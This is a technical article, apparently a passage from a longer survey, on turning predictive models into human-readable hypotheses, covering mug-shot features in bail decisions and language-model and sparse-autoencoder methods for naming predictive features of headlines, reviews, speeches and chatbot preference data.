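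The 28 percent is 0.0061 divided by 0.0218, which compares how well the two features and the complete list of readable variables predict judges' decisions. The network is not part of this comparison. The two features could reach 28 percent even if the complete list explained almost nothing about those decisions.

Without the two features, the older variables, including the workers' guesses, reach somewhere between 0.0162 and 0.0183. The upper limit is what they reach once well-groomed is added. The two features therefore add between 0.0035 and 0.0056 to the older variables. This is 16 to 26 percent of the final 0.0218, so it would also be wrong to read the 28 percent as what they add.

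With the average detention rate as the baseline, the two features recover 18 percent of the model's predictive signal by R² (0.0061 of 0.0331). By AUC, they recover 42 percent (0.053 of 0.125). The complete list of readable variables recovers 66 percent by R² and 81 percent by AUC.

The list recovers 66 percent of the network's accuracy but accounts for only 27 percent of the variation in its predictions (the 0.2727 in the table). Dell and Rambachan treat the second figure as an analogue of completeness and conclude from it that most of what the network detects remains unnamed. The two figures differ partly because some of the variation in the network's predictions is error. The list also contains information that the network lacks. For example, the heavy-faced ratings still help predict judges' decisions after the regression includes the network's prediction.

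Adding the network's prediction to a regression on the complete list raises the R² with judges' decisions from 0.0218 to 0.0387, so about 0.017 of the network's R² of 0.0331 is signal that the list lacks. By this estimate, people have named roughly half of the network's signal about judges' decisions, and much of that half comes from gender and other features that researchers knew about before the study.

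All of the R²s with judges' decisions are tiny, even though detention rates differ considerably between defendants. A difference of one standard deviation in grooming goes with a difference of 2.0 percentage points in the detention rate. Squaring 0.020 and dividing by 0.179, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 23.3 percent of the time, gives an R² of about 0.002. Yet the best-groomed quarter of defendants were 5.5 percentage points less likely to go to jail than the worst-groomed quarter. For heavy faces the difference was 7 points. Both differences are larger than the one between violent and nonviolent arrests.

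### What practitioners knew

People who work in the courts may not have known about these features. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on. The staff mentioned criminal records, the social circumstances behind a record and judges' misunderstandings of the law. Apart from race, none of them mentioned the defendant's appearance.

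The practitioners then looked at pairs of real mug shots, matched on gender and race, and guessed which defendant the judge had detained. When asked afterwards what matters in a defendant's appearance, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their 360 guesses predicted the judges' decisions with an R² of 0.0165, almost the same as the network's 0.0166 on these cases. Together, the guesses and the network reached 0.0338, slightly more than the sum of their separate R² values.

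Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the practitioners and the network rely on largely unrelated signals. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few guesses, but they suggest that the network performs well below the best possible predictor from a mug shot. If so, the recovered shares above overstate completeness. The practitioners could also use their knowledge to make guesses, but they put little of it into words.

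### Randomly morphed faces

Grooming could predict detention without influencing judges. Well-groomed defendants might speak more confidently or have fewer problems with drugs. The two features still predicted decisions after Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for drug arrests and ratings of mental health and socioeconomic status, but such controls cannot rule out every alternative explanation.

They therefore ran an experiment with 500 online participants for each feature. The participants played the judge and chose which of two artificial defendants to detain, based on a face, a charge and a prior record. The experiment randomized which of the two faces looked better groomed, or heavier, and the defendants did not speak, so confidence in court could not affect the result.

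Participants were more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. According to the working paper, the effect was 1.3 percentage points for grooming (p = 0.055) and 1.9 points for heavy faces (p < 0.01). These effects are small given that the faces in a pair differed by about four standard deviations. By comparison, participants were 31 points more likely to detain a defendant whose charge and record put them in the top tenth for risk of rearrest than one in the bottom tenth.

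The experiment supports the idea that appearance itself matters, with stronger evidence for heavy faces than for grooming. It does not show how much appearance matters in court, because the participants were not judges and morphing one feature also changes others slightly. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle the question, such as one that changes defendants' grooming before their hearings.

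### How often the procedure could be repeated

Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two features. They write that as long as some variation in the predictions remains unexplained, "the hypothesis generation crank could be turned again and again". They aimed to show that the procedure works and can be repeated, and left a full explanation of judges' decisions to future work, preferably with data from other places. The readable variables leave 73 percent of the variation unexplained partly because the study stopped early, so this figure does not measure how much people could name with more effort.

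One obstacle they name is that matching gets harder with each new feature, and they consider the number of possible rounds an open question. Suppose researchers divide every feature into five levels and require detained and released defendants to match on all of them. Two features give 25 combinations, but six give 15,625. The training data contain only about 17,400 released defendants, so many detained defendants with unusual combinations would have no match. Wider levels would make matches easier to find, but the morphs would again show some differences in the matched features.

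Each round also takes a lot of human work. For grooming alone, Ludwig and Mullainathan collected 192,280 ratings. They suggest that language models that can process images might eventually replace the people who name the differences between morphed faces.

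## Hypotheses written by language models

With text, a language model can do the naming that Ludwig and Mullainathan paid online workers to do. But the patterns that predict clicks are weak and show up only across thousands of headlines, while a language model can compare only a few examples at a time. Some researchers show the model small batches of labeled examples. Others have it name the units of a network that predicts the outcome, or of a sparse autoencoder trained without the outcome.

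### Rules revised on errors

HypoGeniC, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), has a language model learn directly from labeled examples.

1. The language model reads a description of the task and a few labeled examples. It writes several rules, such as "headlines that pose a rhetorical question get fewer clicks".
2. The model applies the rules to further examples, and each rule's score rises or falls with its successes and failures.
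3. The examples that the rules get wrong accumulate. When there are enough of them, the model reads them and writes a new rule.
4. The highest-scoring rules stay in the list, and the process continues with the next examples.

A rule's score is its accuracy so far plus a bonus, which is larger for rules that have been tested on few examples. Without the bonus, a good new rule could drop out after one wrong prediction. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, ran a small version of this method that started from ten examples and kept five rules. It generated a new rule whenever the old ones had failed on two examples from each class.

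Learning from errors is risky when the outcome is noisy. An Upworthy headline that lost by chance looks like any other error, so the model may write a rule to explain a chance result. Testing the rule on many more examples would show that it doesn't hold, but the language model has to read another text for each test. Movva and colleagues report that the original experiments used only 200 training examples.

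### Names for the units of a narrow layer

In *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024), Zhong, Wang and colleagues use a small neural network to find patterns and a language model only to describe them. The network reduces a text's embedding to a short list of numbers, say 20, and predicts an outcome such as clicks from those numbers alone.

A language model then reads texts sorted by the value of one unit and proposes names for whatever increases along the list. An annotator marks every text in the training set for each proposed name. The method keeps a name only if the annotator's marks for it improve the prediction, and it repeats the naming for several rounds.

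This method uses all the training data, but the network's units can be hard to name. The network is trained only to predict the outcome, so one unit may respond both to surprise and to stories about women if both attract clicks. No short name would fit such a unit well. Movva and colleagues call this method NLParam and compare their own method with it.

### Names for the units of a sparse autoencoder

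HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues, postpones prediction until the units exist. Its first step trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the texts, without the outcomes. For a text with embedding e, the autoencoder computes a list of unit values z and then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂))

ê = W₂z + b₃

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to reduce the squared distance ‖e − ê‖². TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. With only k units available for each text, the autoencoder reconstructs e best if each unit represents something that recurs across texts. These units often match concepts people can name.

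The total number of units, M, controls how specific each unit is. Movva and colleagues give the example of restaurant reviews, where an autoencoder with 16 units might have one unit for prices, while one with 32 might have separate units for high and low prices. They chose M and k by how well the selected units predicted the outcome on validation data. For headlines they combined two autoencoders, with 256 and 32 units. They used 1,024 units for reviews and 4,096 for speeches.

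The second step selects units with a *lasso* regression, which chooses the weights β that minimize

(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here y lists the outcomes of the N training texts, each row of Z holds one text's unit values, and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The second term penalizes every weight, so a unit stays in the regression only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh its penalty. If the units were standardized and uncorrelated, the lasso would move each weight towards zero by λ/2 and drop every unit whose unpenalized weight was smaller than λ/2 in absolute value. When two units carry nearly the same information, the lasso tends to keep only one.

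Movva and colleagues adjust λ until exactly 20 units remain. If the outcome has two values, they use log loss instead of squared error. For headline pairs, Z contains headline A's unit values minus headline B's.

In the third step, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a unit strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a property that only the strongly activating texts have. GPT-4o is told to make the property as specific as possible while still covering all ten of those texts. If they all mention Golden or Labrador retrievers, for example, it should answer "mentions retriever dogs" rather than "mentions dogs".

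GPT-4o writes three candidate names for each unit. GPT-4o-mini then checks each candidate on 200 other texts, half with high unit values and half with low. The method keeps the candidate with the highest F1 score. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the fraction of texts matching the name that activate the unit strongly, and R (recall) is the fraction of strongly activating texts that match the name.

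Movva and colleagues also prove that a good enough name keeps most of its unit's predictive value. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

|S(name) − S(unit)| ≤ (1 − min(P, R)) ÷ q

where P and R now refer to all texts, and q is the fraction of texts that don't activate the unit or the fraction that don't match the name, whichever is smaller. The guarantee is weak for headlines. A name with a precision and recall of 0.8, for a unit active in 5 percent of texts, could lose up to 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. Of the 15 headline hypotheses that proved significant, 14 have an S of 0.16 or less, so the bound alone would allow such a name to lose everything. The evidence that the names work has to come from held-out data.

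### Headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues used each method to generate 20 hypotheses for each of three tasks: predicting which Upworthy headline got more clicks, how many stars a Yelp restaurant review gave, and whether a speaker in the 2005–07 US Congress was a Republican or a Democrat. They put every list through the same marking and regression on held-out texts. BERTopic, the fourth method in the table, groups similar texts into topics, which a language model then names.

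| Method | Headlines (AUC) | Reviews (R²) | Speeches (AUC) | Significant hypotheses | Time and cost for speeches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypotheSAEs | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 45 of 60 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 24 of 60 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 23 of 60 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 20 of 60 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

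A hypothesis counts as significant if it predicts the outcome when the regression also includes the other 19. The threshold is strict, at p < 0.0025, because there are 20 tests. This count favors lists of distinct hypotheses, since two hypotheses with the same meaning split the same signal. HypotheSAEs leads by much more on this count than on AUC. For headlines, it has 15 significant hypotheses and NLParam has 5, but their AUCs differ by only 0.03.

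Most of the cost difference comes from how often a language model reads the training texts. HypoGeniC and NLParam use a language model to score hypotheses during the search, so Movva and colleagues limited both to 20,000 speeches. HypotheSAEs used all 114,000, because computing a unit's value takes little arithmetic. Generating one name per unit and skipping the F1 check reduced the cost of HypotheSAEs on the speeches to 15 cents. This version produced 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15, with the same AUC.

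The comparison is not entirely even, because HypoGeniC wrote its rules with GPT-4o-mini, its default, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o for names. HypoGeniC might have narrowed the gap with a stronger model. However, both competing language-model methods had much more training data than in their original publications.

HypoGeniC had the highest R² on restaurant reviews, but its best hypotheses nearly restate the rating. "Expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" has an R² of 0.67 by itself. An annotator who decides whether a review expresses disappointment is already estimating the star rating, so the hypothesis explains little about what made the meal bad. An extreme example would be the hypothesis "is a headline that many people would click on", which could score well on Upworthy's data if the annotator were good at guessing clicks.

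HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices. Reviews that mention food poisoning average 2.3 stars lower than others, but they are so rare that the hypothesis has an R² of only 0.02. But six of the 15 significant hypotheses are about bad service or staff, and the most predictive one, with an R² of 0.61, is only a broad statement of dissatisfaction with service, staff or management. Restatements and discoveries can both raise the recovered share, so someone still has to read the hypotheses to tell them apart.

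### Choices between chatbot responses

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices but usually doesn't show what people liked about the responses. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to describe such choices.

They subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. The autoencoder has 32 units, about four of which are active for any one pair. A unit's value is positive when response A has more of a property and negative when B has more. For each unit, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and describes the difference. It does this five times, with different pairs each time.

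GPT-5-mini then marks 300 held-out pairs for each description, with +1 if it fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if neither. The description whose marks correlate best with the unit's values becomes its name, and units without a statistically significant correlation drop out of the later analysis. To estimate how each remaining property relates to people's choices, Movva, Milli and colleagues fit the regression

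Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where σ converts a score into a probability as before, z is the unit's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. They include length because people often prefer longer responses, which could make any property of long responses look attractive.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. As a ceiling, they fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. The shares below are calculated from the AUCs they report for five of the datasets. The last two columns come from the feature lists in the 2025 preprint, which cover all seven.

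| Dataset | AUC, reward model | AUC, 32 units | Recovered share | Units with a reliable name | Of these, predict choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% | 22 | 7 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% | 23 | 13 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% | 31 | 29 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% | 25 | 12 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% | 24 | 15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | not reported | not reported | – | 16 | 7 |
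| Tulu 3 | not reported | not reported | – | 19 | 15 |

The five shares average 67 percent, which is high for so few units. The regression used the exact values of all 32 units, including those without a reliable name, so the figure measures the units rather than their written descriptions. Marks based on the descriptions would probably predict less well, because a short phrase rarely captures everything a unit responds to.

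The recovered share also looks larger on the AUC scale than on the R² scale. Converted to R² under the same assumptions as before, the average AUCs of 0.672 and 0.766 become 0.090 and 0.208, so the units recover about 43 percent of the reward model's signal. LMArena's 93 percent is high partly because the reward model was not very accurate there. An 8-billion-parameter reward model did no better in practice, with 68.7 percent accuracy on Community Alignment compared with 68.6 percent for the smaller one.

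HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between responses based on helpfulness or harmlessness, has the lowest share. Even a regression on the full embeddings reaches an AUC of only 0.647, so much of the loss occurs before the autoencoder. The embeddings represent only the responses, but whether a response is good can depend on the prompt. When Movva, Milli and colleagues added interactions between prompt and response, the AUC rose to 0.674.

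Two reward models published in 2026 use sparse autoencoders on a language model's internal representations instead of on embeddings. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the autoencoder is part of the reward model. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts preferences from a set of autoencoder directions and outperforms most mainstream reward models on three tasks, with less than 1 percent of the trainable parameters. This suggests that using sparse units need not reduce accuracy much if they start from richer representations. Researchers would still have to name the directions and test those names before counting the accuracy as recovered by readable hypotheses.

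### What the named units reveal about people's choices

On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses, a response that refuses the request is 31 percentage points less likely to win. Movva, Milli and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values on the unit for refusal and found that visitors had mostly chosen an unsafe response over a justified refusal. When they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values and trained a new reward model, accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. Other scores hardly changed.

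A name can be accurate and still mislead readers. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize sustainability are 34 points less likely to win, and the pairs suggest that this is because the topic was often irrelevant. For example, someone who wanted an outfit for a formal event got advice to rent one or buy second-hand for the sake of the planet. A reader who saw only the name might conclude that the participants don't care about the environment, although three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

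Some participants in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing, and the autoencoder was not given these explanations. GPT-5 judged that 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the four active units, compared with 33.3 percent for four inactive units chosen at random. Three outside machine learning researchers rated 47 predictive features from five datasets. By majority, they found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

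*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses prompting alone to describe the same kind of data. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices, and the method then groups and ranks them. Movva, Milli and colleagues compared ten of their own features with ten of these principles on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both lists were included in one regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each list contained signal that the other lacked. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics, and none mentioned LMArena's preference for unsafe responses.

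### Prior belief or data

A language model trained on a lot of text about clickbait could write the hypothesis "asks a question directly to the reader" without seeing any Upworthy headlines. If most of its hypotheses come from that earlier training, they restate common knowledge and reveal little about what a predictor has learned from the data.

Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the examples from the prompt. They used five tasks: recognizing fake hotel reviews, unhealthy online comments, funny Reddit posts, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and questions about images that lead GPT-4o to report objects that aren't there. GPT-4o wrote five hypotheses per task, with or without labeled examples. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

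| Method | Best hypothesis, no examples | Best hypothesis, with examples | Several hypotheses, no examples | Several hypotheses, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt | 68.6% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 65.7% |
| Repeated refinement | 70.4% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| HypoGeniC | 68.7% | 67.2% | 66.2% | 65.2% |

The examples made almost no difference. Two other language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave similar results with a single prompt. Nine people who compared pairs of hypotheses slightly preferred the ones written without examples, and GPT-4o rated those slightly more novel (2.67 versus 2.45 on a five-point scale).

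Reversing the labels in the prompt is a harsher test. The best hypothesis's accuracy fell from 68.6 percent to 65.2 percent, and to 67.5 percent when the prompt listed each example next to its label. If GPT-4o had just described the texts labeled as positive, its hypotheses would have described the wrong class, and the best one's accuracy should have fallen to about 31 percent. In a smaller test with positive and negative sentiment, GPT-4o also had to cite the examples that supported its hypothesis. It avoided citing mislabeled examples even when five of six labels were wrong.

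Ignoring the labels was reasonable here. The prompt described the task, and anyone who knows what a funny post is would suspect an error if the labels were reversed. There were also very few examples, usually 30, which makes prior knowledge a better guide than the labels. Suppose a property appears in 60 percent of positive texts and 40 percent of negative ones. With 15 texts of each kind, it would appear in nine positive texts and six negative ones on average. About 18 percent of useless properties that appear in half of all texts would show a gap at least that large by chance.

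The experiment still used some data when the prompt contained no examples, because during repeated refinement GPT-4o was told how accurate its earlier hypotheses had been on validation data. With refinement, its average hypothesis was right 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for a single prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that data help to select hypotheses, even if examples in the prompt hardly help to write them. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a related experiment in which more worked examples in the prompt made hypotheses more often correct but less novel.

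Prior knowledge doesn't help when the rule is arbitrary. Movva and colleagues labeled Wikipedia articles positive if they belonged to any of five unrelated topics, including Simpsons episodes, Atlantic hurricanes and roads in the northeastern United States. HypotheSAEs identified two topics exactly and came close on the other three, with an AUC of 0.84. HypoGeniC had an AUC of 0.60, and two of its five hypotheses had nothing to do with any of the topics. Reliance on prior belief may not fully explain HypoGeniC's poor performance, because NLParam, which learns from all the articles, matched the topics just as poorly, though its AUC was higher at 0.69.

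*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) also uses invented rules, such as "a red object on the left". With GPT-4o, HypoGeniC averaged 62.5 out of 100 on two sets of such problems. Repeated refinement scored 96.7 on one set and 50.0 on the other. So a language model can learn an unfamiliar rule from examples, but not reliably.

This problem affects HypotheSAEs much less, because GPT-4o isn't shown which headlines won. Its prompt contains headlines sorted by a unit's value and doesn't mention clicks, so its priors about clickbait can't affect which units the lasso selects. They can still affect the wording, for example if GPT-4o gives an unfamiliar pattern a familiar name. The F1 check catches this only when the name fits the texts badly.

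There is also some evidence that the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs add to what others had proposed. Batista and Ross had earlier used a language model to write hypotheses about the same Upworthy headlines and had people validate five of them. Movva and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.59 for those five. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raises the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remain significant alongside the older five.

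A hypothesis counts towards the recovered share if it predicts held-out clicks, even if it is common knowledge. To find out how much people have learned from the data, researchers could first have a language model write 20 hypotheses from the task description alone and measure the share they recover. Only the increase after adding hypotheses found in the data would count as new.

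## Where signal is lost between the predictor and the written hypothesis

If hypotheses recover 60 percent of a predictor's advantage, that figure alone doesn't show what happened to the other 40 percent. The autoencoder may have dropped the pattern, the researchers may have kept too few units, or the sentences may describe the units badly. To find out, Movva and colleagues measured accuracy at four points in HypotheSAEs, their method of naming the units of a sparse autoencoder. At each point, a regression predicts the outcome from the information that is left:

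1. the full embedding
2. the values of all the autoencoder's units
3. the values of the 20 units that the lasso selected
4. the yes-or-no marks for the 20 sentences that describe those units

| Texts | Step with the largest loss | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines | From the embedding to all units (0.08 AUC) | More headlines, or a larger autoencoder |
| Restaurant reviews | From 20 units to 20 sentences (0.06 R²) | Better sentences or better marking |
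| Speeches | From 4,096 units to 20 units | More hypotheses |

For speeches, the 20 sentences predicted the party as well as the 20 units did, so putting the units into words lost no predictive power. Movva and colleagues found more significant hypotheses when they generated 100 instead of the original 20 (33 compared with 15).

The loss on the headlines is harder to fix. Movva and colleagues found that larger autoencoders didn't improve the AUC, perhaps because some 14,000 headlines are too few to train more units. The training objective may also contribute. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the embedding without click data, so training does little to encourage a unit for a property that affects clicks but barely changes the embedding. If none of the later steps improved accuracy, the embedding had an AUC of at least 0.77, and the 20 sentences recover at most 71 percent of its improvement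 over guessing.

Some signal can already be missing from the embeddings. In their study of choices between chatbot responses, Movva, Milli and colleagues found that 32 autoencoder units kept 84 percent of the embeddings' AUC gain over guessing, but only 67 percent of a fine-tuned reward model's. The embeddings therefore had about 80 percent of the reward model's gain. Of the 33 percentage points that the units missed, roughly 20 were already missing from the embeddings, so a larger autoencoder could not have recovered them.

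### Good reconstruction, poor units

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when its units don't match real features of the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data in which every point is a sum of a few features drawn from a known list of 3,200. Three types of autoencoder explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings. This is reassuring for HypotheSAEs, which uses TopK, but real embeddings may not be built from separate features.

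Units that mix several features can still predict the outcome, so the mixing may go unnoticed until someone tries to name them. Enlarging the autoencoder can also make naming harder. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions of units from two autoencoders trained on the same language model, one with about 16,000 units and one with about 65,000. *Clarity*, which tests whether texts written to fit a description activate the unit more strongly than ordinary texts do, was 0.57 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.46 for the larger. The researchers suspect that the larger autoencoder splits concepts so finely that a language model struggles to state the differences. A researcher who enlarges the autoencoder to keep more of the embedding's signal may therefore lose some of that signal when naming the units.

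### What the inequality guarantees

Movva and colleagues proved that replacing a unit with its description changes S, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the property, by at most (1 − min(P, R)) ÷ q. P and R are the description's precision and recall, and q is the fraction of texts that the unit leaves out or the fraction that the description leaves out, whichever is smaller.

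Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 1,000 headlines. Of these 100, 70 won their comparisons, and 450 of the other 900 won theirs. S(unit) is therefore 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The description also fits 100 headlines, and the unit is active on 80 of them. P and R are both 0.8 and q is 0.9, so S can change by at most 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

The change in S depends on how often the 20 headlines that the description misses and the 20 that it wrongly includes win. If both sets are typical, the missed ones win 70 percent of the time and the wrongly included ones 50 percent. The description's headlines then win 66 percent of the time and all others 50.4 percent, so S is 0.156. In the worst case, every missed headline wins and every wrongly included one loses. The description's headlines then win 50 percent of the time and all others 52.2 percent, so S is −0.022, a change of 0.22.

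The inequality allows for mistakes that line up perfectly with the outcome, which is unlikely unless something about the outcome causes them. With typical mistakes, the description, though fairly accurate, keeps 78 percent of the unit's S but only 60 percent of its R², which depends on the square of S.

The guarantee applies to one hypothesis at a time, while the recovered share depends on how well the whole list predicts. Suppose two units are each active on 100 headlines and share 80 of them. The 20 that activate only the first unit usually win, and the 20 that activate only the second usually lose. A language model might give both units the same description, which fits the 80 shared headlines and ten from each group of 20. Its precision and recall are 0.9 for both units, so each S changes by at most 0.11. But the shared description produces two identical columns of marks, and a regression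 on them can't distinguish the usual winners from the usual losers, which the units separated perfectly. A list can also predict better than its individual hypotheses suggest, when one captures what another misses.

The F1 score that HypotheSAEs uses to choose descriptions doesn't measure the precision in the inequality either, because it excludes texts that don't activate the unit at all. Suppose a unit is active on 50 of 1,000 texts, and its description fits 40 of those 50 and 2 percent of the other 950. The 19 false matches reduce precision to 40/59, or 0.68, but the F1 score would exclude all of them.

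### Ten descriptions of each unit

Despite this gap, the F1 score helps pick better descriptions. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten descriptions for each of the 20 most predictive units in the restaurant reviews. They put each unit's highest-scoring description in one list and its lowest-scoring description in another, then had GPT-4o-mini mark 10,000 held-out reviews against both lists.

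The median F1 score was 0.79 for the best descriptions and 0.53 for the worst. The best list had an R² of 0.76 with the star ratings, and the worst had 0.61. For 17 of the 20 units, the description with the higher F1 score also predicted ratings better. One unit's best description, about disputes over billing or refunds, had an R² of 0.10. Its worst, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem or complaint, had an R² of 0.003. The same model wrote both descriptions using the same prompt but different sample reviews.

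An unlucky choice of description can lower R² by 0.15, more than twice the loss from naming in the main experiment. However, the main experiment also reached an R² of 0.76 with only three candidates per unit, so adding seven more barely improved the result. The units' own values must have had an R² of about 0.82, and asking GPT-4o again with the same prompt seems unlikely to close the remaining gap of 0.06.

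Movva and colleagues tested other ways to raise the F1 score on 100 units. Using five candidates instead of three added 0.01. Showing GPT-4o 50 texts instead of 20 had no effect, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help. Showing the texts in one list sorted by activation, instead of in two separate groups, lowered the score by 0.06.

### Four causes of loss in the last step

Movva and colleagues name several possible causes for the loss on reviews but don't separate them, which would take a different experiment for each. An accurate sentence for a unit may not exist, or the search may have missed it. The annotator may have misapplied a good sentence, or the yes-or-no marks may have discarded how strongly it applies.

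| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The marks discard degree | Replace each unit's values with 1 or 0, without using any sentences | R² falls |
| The annotator misapplies the sentence | Have careful people or a stronger model mark the same texts for the same sentences | R² rises |
| The search missed a better sentence | Have people or a stronger model write new sentences for the same units | A new sentence fits its unit better, and R² rises |
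| No accurate sentence exists | Run the same search on artificial units with known descriptions | The search succeeds on these but keeps failing on the real unit |

The last experiment can only make it more likely that no accurate sentence exists, since someone might still find one.

A yes-or-no label records whether a text fits a hypothesis, but not how strongly. If an outcome rises linearly with a normally distributed property, a label that splits the texts in half keeps 64 percent of the property's R², and one that marks only the top tenth keeps 34 percent. The loss is probably smaller for autoencoder units, because most of them are zero for most texts and a label can still show whether a unit is active. Several overlapping hypotheses can also recover some of the lost degree. For example, a review that fits only "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" may be milder than one that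 also fits "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff".

Signal can also be lost in annotation. GPT-4o-mini, which marked the texts for HypotheSAEs, often disagrees with a stronger model about borderline cases. Puri and colleagues had several models rate whether texts expressed a concept clearly, partly or not at all. GPT-4o-mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93.4 percent of the cases GPT-4o rated as absent, 79.3 percent of those it rated as clear, and 44.8 percent of those it rated as partial. There were more partial cases (24,766) than clear ones (19,716).

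Even with 93.4 percent agreement, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with GPT-4o on some 16,000 of the 243,233 cases where GPT-4o rated the concept as absent, almost as many as there were clear cases of the concept. If GPT-4o-mini marked even half of those 16,000 as a match, the marks for a rare property would contain many false positives. GPT-4o can also be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement, not error. Researchers can correct an estimate for annotator noise, but they need better marks to tell which sentences were good.

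The HypotheSAEs prompt tells the annotator to answer "no" when uncertain. This probably prevents some false positives, but it also records many partial cases as absent. Without separate experiments, it is therefore hard to distinguish annotation errors from the information lost by reducing a matter of degree to yes or no.

Signal can be lost because a description is bad or because the unit is hard to describe, and the clarity and purity measures in *FADE* help to distinguish the two. Purity is high if the texts that activate the unit most strongly all express the described concept. Puri and colleagues found a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Purity was high, but clarity was low because most sentences about belts don't activate the unit. A better description clearly exists. Another unit responded to the word "each" and to many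 unrelated words, so its purity was low. A short phrase can't describe such a unit accurately, although a long list might.

Indescribable units matter only if they carry signal that the others lack. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a network they had trained to recognize AI-written text. They fitted autoencoders to four of its layers and had a language model describe each unit. The same model then used the descriptions to predict how strongly the units respond to various texts. Dugan and colleagues kept only units whose predicted and actual responses had a rank correlation of at least 0.7.

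On texts similar to its training data, the network had an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.995 for a regression on all units and 0.992 for one on the well-described units. Nearly all of the signal was therefore available from units with fairly good descriptions. The loss was larger for autoencoders that came from the original language model, before any training on detection. On one set of unfamiliar texts, their AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.882.

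Neither result measures how much signal readable hypotheses recover, because the network still computes every unit's value. A rank correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in rank unexplained, so ratings based only on the written hypotheses could predict much less well than the network's values.

### Tests with a known answer

When researchers build a function themselves, they know that an accurate description of it exists. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2023) uses 54 such functions, each of which gives high values to texts related to a phrase such as "sports". The paper's method, SASC, finds three-word sequences that produce high values and has GPT-3 summarize them in five candidate descriptions. GPT-3 then writes sentences that fit each candidate and others that don't. SASC keeps the candidate for which the function's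 values differ most between the two sets.

SASC found an essentially correct description for 88 percent of the functions. This fell to 67 percent when the word sequences came from an unrelated set of texts, and to 68 percent when Singh and colleagues added a lot of noise to the functions' values. Without the test on new sentences, these figures dropped to 75, 54 and 46 percent, so testing candidates helped most when the values were noisy.

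Some failures came from the material that GPT-3 had to summarize. It described the function for "ungrammatical" as "language", perhaps because three words are often too few to show a grammatical error. Other descriptions were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory". These functions are easy to describe because a short phrase defines each one, which may not be true of a unit in a real autoencoder.

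*FIND* (2023) is a benchmark of functions with known behavior, some of them complicated, for language models to describe. A model can choose inputs, run the function on them and revise its description. The best agent that worked this way did better than methods that only summarize given examples, but it still failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture the overall behavior and miss local details. For example, a description might say that a function gives a country's capital but omit that it doesn't do so for countries in Asia. A headline predictor could similarly favor questions only in stories about science, and a hypothesis that mentioned questions but not science would lose the part of the signal that depends on the topic.

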